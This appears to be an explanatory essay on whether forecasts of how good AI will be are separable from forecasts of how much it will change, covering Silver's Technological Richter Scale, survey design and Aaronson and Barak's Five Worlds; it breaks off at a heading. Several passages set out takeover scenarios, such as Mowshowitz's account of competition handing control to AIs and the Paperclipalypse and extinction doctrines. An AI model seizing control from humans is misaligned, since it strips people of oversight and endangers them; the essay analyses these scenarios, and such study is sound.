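# Are views on how good AI will be separate from views on how much it will change?

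## Two questions about AI: how good and how big

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to combine answers to two questions: whether the changes AI brings will be good or bad on balance, and how much AI will change. The first answer is the *valence* of AI, which runs from doom to bloom. The second is its *magnitude*, which runs from incremental to transformative, regardless of whether anybody welcomes the change. An "AI optimist" might be a person who expects AI to do a great deal or one who expects it to do good, and people who use the term often don't say which they mean.

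All four combinations are easy to imagine. If the change is small and good, clerks might get through their paperwork faster, and incomes might end up slightly higher than they would have been. If it is small and bad, paperwork might take as long as ever while people also have to sort through machine-written junk in their inboxes. If it is large and good, AI might find cures for most diseases and make most goods cheap. If it is large and bad, humanity might die out or end up under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow because machines watch everyone.

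SeanMcP's *Four perspectives on AI* charts programmers' views, with "Transformative" on the horizontal axis and "Positive" on the vertical. Skeptical programmers, at the bottom left, think AI is over-hyped and no net gain. Pragmatists, at the top left, use the tools for today's task and drop them when they fail. Wary programmers, at the bottom right, expect dramatic change with severe harm and have a "p(doom)" number, their probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Optimists, at the top right, expect radical improvement in medicine and the environment. SeanMcP was answering another developer, who had sorted programmers into a fearful first stage and a curious second one. He thought two beliefs explained the reactions better than stages of maturity. Dan Q (2025) reposted the piece under the same title and explained where he sat on the chart. The chart is one programmer's sketch and includes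 no data on how many people hold each view, but it shows that the two-axis picture comes naturally to people outside the research literature.

### Size without sign

Magnitude is harder to define than valence, because the everyday words for big changes tend to imply approval ("progress") or alarm ("upheaval"). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) define it fairly well in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They started with "transformative AI", the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that brings a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. They found the term too vague and split it into levels. All the levels involve practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the knowledge and resources. Such changes can vary in breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how much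 they alter those parts).

Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons and electricity can be placed on this scale without deciding which was the better invention. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also write that AI systems that plan a whole economy "could be very positive or very negative". The top level does depend slightly on value, since one test for it is a radical change in the measures of human progress and well-being, but those measures can fall as well as rise. Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which runs from 1 to 10, also tries to rate a technology's effect on society regardless of whether that effect is good or bad.

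### Three meanings of "separable"

A person who calls the two questions separate may be making any of three claims.

*Logical separability* means that every combination of valence and magnitude is coherent. The four stories above establish this, as long as valence means only whether the change is good or bad.

*Statistical independence* means that knowing one answer doesn't help you predict the other. It can apply to outcomes, such as whether AI changed a great deal and whether it went well, or to opinions, such as whether your neighbour expects great change and whether she is worried.

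*Psychological separability* means that people form the two judgments separately, so that moving one leaves the other where it was.

People have confused the logical claim with the statistical one before, in the argument over *orthogonality*, the view that any level of machine intelligence can go with any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that Stuart Armstrong, who defended the view, meant that very few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible, but the natural reading of his words is that all pairings are about equally likely. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Short, heavy people exist, but height still predicts weight. The reverse inference does work, because if size and sign are independent, and each has some chance of coming out either way, then every pairing has some chance too, so none can be incoherent.

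Whether the two views are correlated across a population is also little evidence of whether they are linked within one person's thinking. Suppose that 1,000 people learn that AI will change far more than they had thought, and half become more hopeful while half become more fearful. A survey could find no correlation between how much change people expect and how good they expect it to be, even though everyone's view of one affected their view of the other. Now suppose instead that one newspaper convinces its readers that AI will bring large, harmful changes, while another convinces its readers that the changes will be small and beneficial. The two views would be perfectly correlated across these readers, but a reader of the first paper who came to expect only small changes might still expect them to be harmful. Testing whether one view affects the other requires changing one and measuring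 whether the other changes too.

Research on attitudes gives some reason to expect that views on how good AI will be are separate from views on how much it will change. Psychologists have long measured attitudes by having people rate a thing between pairs of opposite adjectives, and Simply Psychology's *Semantic Differential Scale* lists evaluation (good or bad) and potency (how powerful) as different dimensions of the answers. But this finding is about attitudes in general, and the two dimensions can still be correlated on a given topic. The affect heuristic, people's tendency to base several judgments on one overall feeling, would make them more correlated.

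The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a real case that passes the logical test but looks doubtful on the psychological one. They hold that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, whose effects arrive slowly because people and institutions adapt slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) separates their economic argument (better AI does not by itself remove the barriers to adoption) from their safety argument (people can keep control of AI without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals). They write that it is coherent to accept one argument and reject the other, since the two barely overlap. This is close to saying that a reader can accept their view of how much AI will change without accepting their view of how dangerous it is.

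In the same essay, however, they describe worldviews about AI as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that reinforce each other. They warn that anyone who mixes their view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast-approaching superintelligence, risks ending up with an inconsistent hodgepodge. The two points can both be true, because two conclusions may be compatible even when the usual reasons for them are not, and people pick up conclusions along with reasons. But their evidence that worldviews are bundled this way is their own experience of talking past opponents, which is weaker than a measurement.

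### A triangle, not a square

How much AI changes is a separate question from how much people gain or lose by it overall, because large gains and losses can nearly cancel out. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, model how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15 percent a year. In the model, the same automation that raises output also pushes workers out of their occupations, so gains and losses can grow together, and you can't tell from the size of the change which is larger.

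A starker case comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), which defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of the future, with each possible future weighted by its probability. An event that greatly increases that expected value is an existential eucatastrophe. If a totalitarian regime took over the earth, leaving only a slight chance of escape, that would be a catastrophe. If humanity then escaped and recovered, that would be a eucatastrophe. The world would have changed drastically twice, but the expected value of the future would be roughly the same as before the takeover.

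But if AI hardly changes the world, it cannot make the world vastly better or vastly worse. Extinction and an age of great flourishing would each be about as large a change as there could be. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls the good extreme a "natural inverse" of the bad one. Both extremes also appear in the title of a Polish grant acknowledged in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025): "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?"

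On a graph with magnitude on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical one, the possible outcomes fill a triangle. Its tip lies at the left, where nothing changes and nobody gains or loses, and it widens to the right. With magnitude *m* and value *v* on matching scales, *v* lies between −*m* and +*m*. SeanMcP's square still works if height on his chart shows only whether the value is positive or negative. If height shows how much good AI does, the top left and bottom left corners are empty, and his Pragmatist has to move down towards the middle.

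Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts American output per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9 percent growth a year. A second, which nearly touches the first, adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade. That makes a difference of a few thousand dollars per person by 2050, "not trivial but not earth shattering either". The other two lines go sharply in opposite directions, one showing a benign singularity, in which machines end scarcity, and the other extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for either extreme. Their 0.3-point figure is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that goes up to 3.0 points, so the small effect partly reflects their choice of estimate.

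The triangle also explains why a lower estimate of magnitude tends to annoy both camps. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as setting their view against "both utopian and dystopian visions" of AI. A person who moves left along the axis gives up both ends together. (They don't move all the way to the tip. Electricity was no small thing.)

The triangle depends on two assumptions. The first is that an event's magnitude includes everything that follows from it, since the event itself may be tiny. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the origin of life as a probable eucatastrophe, though at the time it was only some unusual chemistry. The second is that outcomes are compared with the world as it would have been without AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk partly by the destruction of humanity's potential, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that by this standard,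 failing to reach a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Someone who measures from the best achievable future can therefore call a world where AI has little effect a huge loss. That judgment uses a different baseline, so it doesn't put the outcome outside the triangle.

### The same point in numbers

Suppose a change has size 1 or 10, with equal probability, and a fair coin flip determines whether it is good or bad. The value of the outcome is then +1, −1, +10 or −10, each with probability one quarter. Sign and size are independent because the change is equally likely to be good or bad at either size.

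Size and *value*, by contrast, are dependent even though their correlation is zero. The average value is 0, and so is the average of size times value, (1 − 1 + 100 − 100)/4. But someone who learns that the value is +10 knows that the size is 10, which had even odds before. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line tendency for value to rise or fall with size, and here value spreads out equally in both directions as size grows. So a survey that asks people how good or bad things will be, with "extremely" at both ends, also partly measures how big they expect the change to be, even if its designers don't intend that.

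Now load the coin. Let the chance of a good result be 0.8 when the change is small and 0.4 when it is large.

| Outcome | Value | Probability, fair coin | Probability, loaded coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and good | +1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Small and bad | −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Large and good | +10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Large and bad | −10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The expected value of a small change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6. For a large change it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. All four outcomes remain possible, so the two questions are still logically separate, but the sign of the expected value now depends on the size of the change. Learning that things went badly raises the chance that the change was large from 1/2 to 3/4. The correlation between size and value is only about −0.18, which many readers of a survey would ignore as weak.

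In the loaded case, the overall chance of a good outcome is 60 percent, but the average value is −0.7. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully tell a pollster that AI will probably turn out well and still think it is a bad bet.

### Three traps in reading surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), its term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the wording and the scores, which run from "Extremely good" (+2) to "Extremely bad" (−2), with "More or less neutral" (0) in the middle.

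Imagine a researcher who puts everything on neutral and a colleague who splits evenly between the two extremes. Both average exactly 0. The neutral one may be indifferent. The other is *ambivalent*, which means holding strong positive and strong negative expectations at once, and is about as far from indifference as the scale allows. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported, 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, and Grace and colleagues concluded that an axis from optimism to pessimism was too simple for such views. (The 64 percent includes people who put one percent on each, so it doesn't show that most researchers are torn.)

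Psychologists avoid this problem by asking about the good and the bad separately. One common index of ambivalence triples the weaker reaction and subtracts the stronger. It gives 8 when both reactions are 4, 0 when both are 0, and −4 when one is 4 and the other is 0. Polls that offer a single choice between good, bad and neutral lose this information. Questions about "concern" have a similar weakness, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their own survey. A scenario may worry people because they think it is likely or because they think it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which.

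Many surveys ask when some level of AI will arrive, but an early date is not necessarily a forecast of great change. The dates are also unreliable. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2047. Researchers gave an even chance of all *occupations* being fully automatable only by 2116, although that sounds like nearly the same event. Both questions also told them to consider feasibility and not adoption, and AI has little effect until people adopt it.

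Narayanan and Kapoor take this further in *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that matches people across most tasks, would not bring sudden effects, because a technology takes decades to spread through an economy. Someone can therefore expect AGI soon and still expect slow change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took roughly that position in December 2024. McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* reports that he expected AGI to arrive sooner than most people did, and to have less immediate effect on society. He had a possible motive for playing it down, since many analysts suspected that he wanted to end an exclusive technology-sharing deal with Microsoft, according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. Whatever his reasons, the two views are consistent. A late date for AGI need not mean little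 change either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of surveillance technology that already existed when they wrote could irreversibly alter policing and the power of states, long before any machine reached a human level.

The last problem is that people answering the AI Impacts question about good and bad outcomes must assume that HLMI will at some point exist. Their answer is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast on the assumption that some event occurs, and it covers only how good or bad a future with HLMI would be. Even a researcher who thinks HLMI will never arrive has to answer about a world she doesn't expect to see. In the loaded coin example, suppose a person gives large change only a 10 percent chance. She puts the chance of a good outcome at 40 percent if the change is large and 80 percent if it isn't. In a survey where she had to assume large change, she would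 answer 40 percent and count as a pessimist. In one that simply asked how AI will turn out, she would answer 76 percent (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) and count as an optimist.

Estimates of how much AI will change can also contain a hidden assumption that it will go well. RAND, the American research organisation, compared economic growth in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with growth in an "Agent World", where it can replace them entirely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, but the analysts had assumed that its AI was safe, aligned (pursuing the goals people intend) and successfully deployed.

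Conditional questions can still show whether a person's view of how good AI will be depends on how much change she assumes. Researchers have to ask her to assume a small change and then a large one, and compare her answers. The AI Impacts question covers only a large change.

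## Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale and its chart of outcomes

Nate Silver, a statistician best known for forecasting elections, introduced the Technological Richter Scale (TRS) in his book *On the Edge* (2024). In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Silver's definition at length and disputes parts of it.

Silver took two features from the earthquake scale. It is logarithmic, so each step up means an effect ten times as powerful. Bigger events are also rarer, so technologies at level 6 come along about ten times as often as those at level 7. (For real earthquakes, one step means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy.)

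The lower half of the scale covers ideas that have limited impact. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 2 is an idea only your family knows about, such as a better way to brine a chicken. At level 3 somebody patents the idea, at level 4 somebody pays for it, and at level 5 it matters within its category, like Cool Ranch Doritos. AI passed these levels long ago, so the debate is about the upper half.

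| Level | What a technology has to be | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, with some effects outside its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disrupting all of society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
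| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking control from humans, other kinds of technological singularity (runaway technological change) |

The scale's intervals go from a year to a decade to a century, so each level is about ten times as rare as the one below. If the pattern continued, a 9 would arrive about once in a thousand years and a 10 about once in ten thousand. That roughly fits what Silver writes. He thinks you can count the 9s on one or two hands, and the current epoch, the Holocene, began about twelve thousand years ago. The pattern fits level 8 less well, because cars, electricity and the internet all arrived within about a century.

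Silver's scale has no unit of measurement, so people have to place technologies by judgment. He puts blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thought this was absurd and ran polls to check. Blockchain lost so badly to several 6s that he moved it down to a low 6 at best, while the microwave lost heavily to the real 7s. Polls like these can rank technologies, but they can't show that a 7 has ten times the effect of a 6.

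### What the chart adds

At each level of the scale, Silver's chart shows outcomes ranging from extraordinarily good on the left to very bad on the right. It therefore forecasts how good or bad the outcome would be for several sizes of change, while the AI Impacts question covers only a large one. The chart also has a line marking the level that AI has already passed.

The one figure that Mowshowitz reports from the chart is for level 10, where Silver has even odds of a very good and a very bad outcome. Mowshowitz's comments on the other levels are mostly about where he disagrees:

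- **Level 7.** He would put at least 90 percent on an outcome that is substantially good or better, if AI could still stop there. He thinks Silver is too pessimistic here.
- **Level 8.** He thinks Silver is too pessimistic here too, and puts at least 70 percent on the best category. His one worry is that AI might enable some highly disruptive technology that nobody can defend against.
- **Level 9.** He finds Silver's spread reasonable, but he can hardly imagine AI reaching a 9 without reaching a 10 soon afterwards.
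- **Level 10.** He expects worse than even odds, though he gives no number.

On Silver's scale, 9s should be about ten times as common as 10s, but Mowshowitz thinks that for AI a 10 is much more likely than a 9, because an AI good enough to be a 9 could probably help build one smarter than people. Before GPT-5 came out, he wrote that models of about that level would be enough to make AI an 8, or about 8.5 once people had made them cheaper and learned to use them well. He expected any substantial advance beyond that to take AI into the 9s and then to 10, which he says you could call an 11 because it would change the fate of the universe. Only 45 percent of the people who answered his Twitter poll agreed that GPT-5-level models would be at least as big as the internet.

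Mowshowitz's view of whether AI will be good or bad depends heavily on how much it changes, because he thinks what would make AI a 10 also makes it dangerous. At level 8, in his account, AI is a very useful tool. At level 10, people have built AIs smarter than themselves, and competition pushes everyone to hand more and more decisions to them, since a company or country that refuses loses to one that doesn't. Control over the future then passes to the AIs, and he doesn't expect many humans to survive that for long. He thinks this happens even if engineers have worked out how to make each AI do what its owner wants, which he doesn't take for granted.

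The weak step in the argument is from competition to ruin. Governments would have very capable AI too, and could use it to foresee the problem and make binding agreements. Mowshowitz thinks any such fix would be hard to find and agree on. He also admits that much of his remaining hope comes from the chance that he is thinking about the whole question the wrong way.

### Optimists who may only be expecting less

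Mowshowitz thinks most arguments that AI will be fine, apart from those he considers nonsense, are arguments that AI won't reach a 10, not that humanity would survive one. He wants people to say openly that they expect an 8 but agree that we should be very worried about a 9 or above. Then everyone could argue about how much AI will change, which is what they disagree on.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben both think AI has a 90 percent chance of going well if it is an 8 on the scale and a 30 percent chance if it is a 10. Ann thinks a 10 is 10 percent likely and Ben thinks it is 80 percent likely, and both give the remaining probability to an 8. Ann's overall chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent, and Ben's is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42 percent. A pollster would call Ann an optimist and Ben a pessimist, even though they agree about how likely AI is to go well at each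 level.

Mowshowitz doesn't count how many real optimists are like Ann. He lists more than thirty arguments that AI won't be transformational, such as the claims that progress is near the top of an S-curve (which he takes seriously) and that AI is only a tool. He also lists thirteen kinds of argument that transformational AI would turn out fine. But he doesn't say how often people use each one, and "most" is hard to check because he decides which ones are nonsense. He grants that there are relatively good arguments that people can get AI to do what they want, which support the view that people could survive a 10.

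Narayanan and Kapoor partly fit Silver's description. They compare AI to electricity, which is an 8 on his scale, but they argue separately that people can keep control of AI.

The venture capital firm a16z fits less well. It describes AI as possibly the most important and best thing that civilization has ever created, "certainly on par with electricity and microchips, and probably beyond those". That is at least an 8 on Silver's scale and more likely a 9, yet a16z expects it to be wonderful. Mowshowitz could reply that a 9 isn't a 10, and that he uses the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen as an example of someone who dismisses the danger because "AI is just math". On that reading, a16z is optimistic and expects AI to have an enormous effect while remaining a tool.

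People inside the AI industry are a clearer exception. In Silver (2026), *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun recalls hearing people in San Francisco give a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and perhaps a 50 percent chance that everyone lives forever, and conclude that the bet is worth taking. Both outcomes are 10s on the scale, so these people's optimism doesn't come from expecting less of AI. This is hearsay about a small and unusual group, so it doesn't refute a claim about most arguments, but it does show that some people expect a 10 and still think the risk is worth taking.

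Silver and Mowshowitz also disagree about level 10. They agree on what a 10 is and differ only on the odds that it would be good or bad, so showing that AI will have a larger or smaller effect than expected could not settle their disagreement.

### Does a 10 have to be very good or very bad?

Mowshowitz thinks Silver got the important point right, that a 10 ends up either very good or very bad. The definition of a 10 doesn't require this. A new epoch could bring huge gains and huge losses that partly cancel. Something like this happened in the last epoch, when humans became the dominant species, which went well on the whole for humans and very badly for many large animals.

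Still, the logarithmic scale makes middling results unlikely. If the best possible outcome at level 8 is worth +1 and the worst −1, then outcomes at level 10, two steps up, run from +100 to −100. If they are spread evenly over that range, the chance of landing between −1 and +1 is 2 in 200, or 1 percent. The other 99 percent of outcomes would be better or worse than anything that could happen at level 8. Yet half of all outcomes would fall between −50 and +50, where gains and losses largely cancel compared with what was possible.

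Nearly every level-10 outcome is very good or very bad by the standards people are used to, but many are mixed when compared with the best and worst that a 10 could bring. The calculation assumes an even spread, and results near zero would be more common if the same events caused most of the gains and most of the losses.

*On the Edge* describes a mixed future of its own. Business Standard quotes Silver's warning that the economy could become "more casino-like", with sharper divisions between the haves and have-nots. According to a reader's condensed version of the passage in the message-board thread *Late Stage Capitalism*, growth might be high but unevenly shared. A few large companies, with the help of their AIs, would have more power than elected governments, and most people wouldn't have fulfilling jobs. Silver calls this future worse than the present but still recognizable, so it would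 probably rate below a 10. Still, the passage shows that he can imagine a very large change with both big gains and big losses.

That story can easily be extended to a 10. Suppose AIs run the planet and care about people only slightly, but enough to spend a tiny share of their vast resources keeping everyone healthy and comfortable. AI would have replaced humans in the dominant position, which is one of Silver's examples of a 10. Most people might be better off than they are today, but humanity could have done far more with those resources and would have no way to regain that future. Someone who cares mainly about the comfort of people alive now would put this outcome on the left of Silver's chart, while someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-run potential would put it on the right.

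### How good and bad get into the measure of size

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where a TRS rating depends partly on value. Silver calls them "something of an odd case" because they don't obviously affect daily life for people in a country with its own nuclear umbrella. He still rates them a 9 in "expected-value terms" because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity.

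Silver ranks nuclear weapons above electricity, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity higher. They consider how much of life has changed, but for nuclear weapons Silver considers how much could be lost.

Silver needs the expected *size* of an invention's effect, ignoring its sign, because good and bad chances cancel in an "expected value." If an invention has a 10 percent chance of an effect worth −1,000 and otherwise has no effect, its expected value is −100 and its expected size is 100. If another has an even chance of +1,000 or −1,000, like Silver's level 10, its expected size is 1,000, but its expected value is 0, as if it didn't matter at all.

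Expected size would be neutral between good and bad if possible benefits counted as much as possible harms, but it isn't clear that they do. Fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press are all rated 9 because of what they did. Nuclear weapons are the only technology on the list rated 9 mainly because of something terrible that might happen. If possible harms can raise a technology's score but possible benefits can't, dangerous technologies will tend to be rated higher.

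The definition of level 10 covers any technology that starts a new epoch. Mowshowitz reads it that way, counting smarter-than-human AI as a 10 even if people stay in control and get what they hoped for. But Silver's first example is AI taking control, which most people would dread, and this could lead readers to put bad outcomes at 10 more often than good ones. Suppose a reader sorts ten futures with equally capable AI, five good and five bad. She puts all five bad ones at 10, because humans have lost control, and three of the good ones at 9, because people are still in charge and life feels fairly familiar. With the other two good ones at 10, five of her seven 10s are bad (71 percent), even though half of the ten futures were good. The link between how much AI changes and whether the change is bad comes from how she sorted the futures. This is a risk for anyone who puts the scale to respondents,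 as a forecasting panel later did.

Value also affects the lower levels of the scale, but in the opposite direction. A level 4 invention needs a buyer, so at least one person has to want it. Mowshowitz argues that the microwave ranks above blockchain partly by citing an estimate from the chatbot Claude that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion. That estimate measures how much good microwaves did, which works well enough for kitchen appliances but would give a low score to something that changed the world mainly by hurting people.

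Wink (2026) separates how good AI will be from how much it will change by plotting them on a two-by-two chart. One axis is Silver's scale, and the other is whether AI will benefit more of us or fewer of us. The end of scarcity is at the top right and apocalypse is at the bottom right. How many people benefit isn't quite the same as whether AI is good on balance, because Silver's casino economy could make total income much higher while most people gained little.

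### Where Silver has placed AI since

In thezvi's *Book Review*, Mowshowitz sums up the position in *On the Edge* as a belief that existential risk is real and important if AI keeps advancing, but that society would lose too much by simply stopping its development. Silver also worried about technological stagnation without AI.

In 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*, Silver gave probabilities for how much AI will change. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, and another 25 percent that it does so over one to three decades. The remaining 50 percent was for AI that matters more than the internet or the car but doesn't fundamentally reshape how people deal with each other across many fields, which left no probability for a smaller outcome. He didn't use TRS levels, but he rates both the internet and the car as 8s in his book, so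 his least dramatic case sounds like a high 8 or a 9, and the other half of his probability presumably covers 9s and 10s.

None of those three forecasts distinguishes good effects from bad ones. AI could have dramatic effects by curing cancer or by killing us. He also separated the size of the effects from their timing, since half of the probability he gave to the most dramatic effects was for the slower version. He said he didn't take it for granted that anyone would build superhuman general intelligence.

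In August 2026 Silver was using AI heavily but still did not assign it a level on the scale. He had spent about 700 hours since March building forecasting models with Claude and ChatGPT, and estimated that AI made the work about 30 percent faster. He used the time saved to build more and better models. He also said that AI had not yet produced new drugs or inventions whose effects ordinary people could feel, and that scepticism was justified in that respect.

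He was firmer that politics could not carry on as normal if AI quickly replaced all human labour. He didn't know whether this would mean actual revolutions, like the American and French ones that accompanied the Industrial Revolution, or whether a forecast of such a world is wrong because its politics are impossible. If the forecast is wrong for that reason, how bad a change looks would affect how large it gets, because people's reaction would limit it.

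Silver described the industry as offering a gamble with a 10 percent chance of destroying everything of value and a 90 percent chance of a utopia where nobody has to work again. He said he didn't want even the utopia. He liked things as they were, when ChatGPT could read the log after his model did something weird at two in the morning, find the problem and let him get to bed sooner.

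## The Five Worlds of AI and who holds each combination of size and sign

On Silver's chart, each size of change has its own spread of good and bad outcomes. In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak drew a tree instead. They took the idea of five worlds from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in how hard certain mathematical problems are for computers. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds can be real, and it always has been, even if nobody can prove which one it is. The future of AI also depends on laws and people's choices, so Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures of their worlds and moves between them.

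"Five Worlds of AI" first separates futures in which AI fizzles from those in which it doesn't. It divides the second group by whether civilization recognizably continues, and then by whether the outcome is good or bad.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilization recognizably continue? | Good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | – | – |
| Futurama | No | Yes | Good |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | Bad |
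| Singularia | No | No | Good |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Bad |

In AI-Fizzle, each gain in reliability might require so much more data and computing power that people remain cheaper for most jobs. AI still replaces some workers and makes others more productive, but, like nuclear power, it never delivers most of what people hoped for.

In Futurama, AI matters about as much as the industrial revolution did. It does much of the work of human experts at a fraction of the cost, people still treat it as a tool, and poverty falls. AI-Dystopia starts from the same technical assumptions, but governments and companies use AI to watch everyone, and a tiny elite gets rich while masses of people lose their jobs. Oppression also gets easier, because machines don't refuse orders the way people sometimes do.

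In Singularia and Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself without needing data or hardware from humans, until it is like a new species. The AIs of Singularia look after people like benevolent gods. The AIs of Paperclipalypse either oppose human existence or don't care about it, and humanity dies out, as the Neanderthals did.

Aaronson and Barak ask whether AI's effects will be good or bad only after they have ruled out a fizzle. In AI-Fizzle, they expect the effects to be "limited for both good and bad". Leaving this world undivided makes sense for people deciding what to worry about, since little is at stake when the effects are small. It works less well for classifying opinions, because someone who expects AI to save office workers an hour a week and someone who expects it to fill the internet with rubbish end up in the same world, although they disagree about whether AI is a good thing.

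Whether AI leads to Futurama or AI-Dystopia depends on people's choices about laws and who owns the machines, while whether it leads to Singularia or Paperclipalypse depends on the AIs' goals. So a person can be hopeful about one pair and gloomy about the other. The first reader to comment on the post liked AI-Fizzle and Futurama best, but thought that if AI could grow far beyond human level, Paperclipalypse was more likely than Singularia. Another reader, Matt, suggested that people who work on AI safety can't agree because one camp is thinking about the first pair and the other about the second.

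To avoid AI-Dystopia, Aaronson and Barak would use anti-trust and open-science rules to stop a few companies or governments from controlling AI. They think almost nothing would prevent Paperclipalypse except a worldwide ban backed by armies. So two people who are equally worried about AI may disagree about whether to spread it more widely or stop it.

People who agree on the facts about a future may still disagree about which world it is. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people could see Futurama where others see AI-Dystopia, just as some people look at modern life and see billions lifted out of poverty while others see inequality. A reader named Isaac Grosof said he would count a future as Singularia if it held joyful, fulfilled beings, human or not. Most people would count human extinction as a catastrophe even if the machines that remained were happy. Forecasters also disagree about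 whether AI's effects will be good or bad. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass* (2024), 245 forecasters put about 30 percent on Futurama and 26 percent on AI-Dystopia.

### Three doctrines and four nicknames

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts into three groups by their views. Two of the groups expect *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI that outdoes the brightest people at everything, to arrive soon.

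Supporters of the dominance doctrine think whoever builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first will rule the world. They expect that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will keep growing, and the leader will eventually be able to use new weapons to disarm every rival at little risk. Supporters of the extinction doctrine agree about how powerful ASI would be but think nobody could control it, so humanity would probably die out or permanently lose its power. Supporters of the replacement doctrine think AI will take over some or most of the tasks people do now, but that countries, labour and capital will carry on in a recognizable form.

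The replacement doctrine differs from the other two on how much AI will change. The dominance and extinction doctrines agree on that but differ on control, which isn't quite the same as differing on how good AI will be. A country that kept control of its ASI might share the benefits or might enslave everyone else. Amadori and colleagues add that a democracy that won the race might not stay one, since an engineer with secret access to the system could seize the state.

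Their scheme leaves out Singularia, where superintelligence arrives and goes well for everyone. In a comment on *Three main views on the future of AI*, a short summary of the paper, one reader listed two hopeful views that the scheme omits. Some people expect humans to merge with AI, and some think an ASI could have nonhuman values that are kind enough to give people a reasonable future. The summary puts the "vast majority" of experts who expect ASI soon in the dominance or extinction camp, but gives no count.

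Within the replacement doctrine, Amadori and colleagues find views that range from great optimism to pessimism and that expect very different amounts of change. They put *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, in this group, although Amodei thinks AI could double the human lifespan and cure or prevent most diseases. This placement makes sense if the size of a change means how much it disrupts countries and markets. It makes less sense if size means how much of life changes, as it does for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, because living to 150 would alter nearly everything about a life. Two people who seem to disagree about how much AI will change may only be measuring different things.

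The investor Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and was an early backer of OpenAI, sorts people by nickname. Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* gives his four types:

- **Doomers** think AI threatens humanity's existence and want to stop it.
- **Gloomers** expect an unstoppable march towards job losses and human displacement.
- **Zoomers** are excited and want to go as fast as possible.
- **Bloomers** are hopeful but want to tap the brakes now and then.

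Hoffman groups people mainly by whether they expect the change from AI to be good or bad. Doomers and gloomers both expect it to be bad, though doomers expect something worse. Zoomers and bloomers both expect it to be good but disagree about how carefully to develop AI. None of these labels fits someone who expects AI to change very little.

Hoffman, who calls himself a bloomer, is cautious about how to develop AI but doesn't expect its effects to be modest. In *What Could Possibly Go Right*, Hoffman and Beato hope that AI will reduce the threat of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They want billions of people to try the technology so that society can correct its mistakes as it goes. That plan works only if the mistakes are small enough to correct, which doomers deny.

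### The same enormous change, for better or worse

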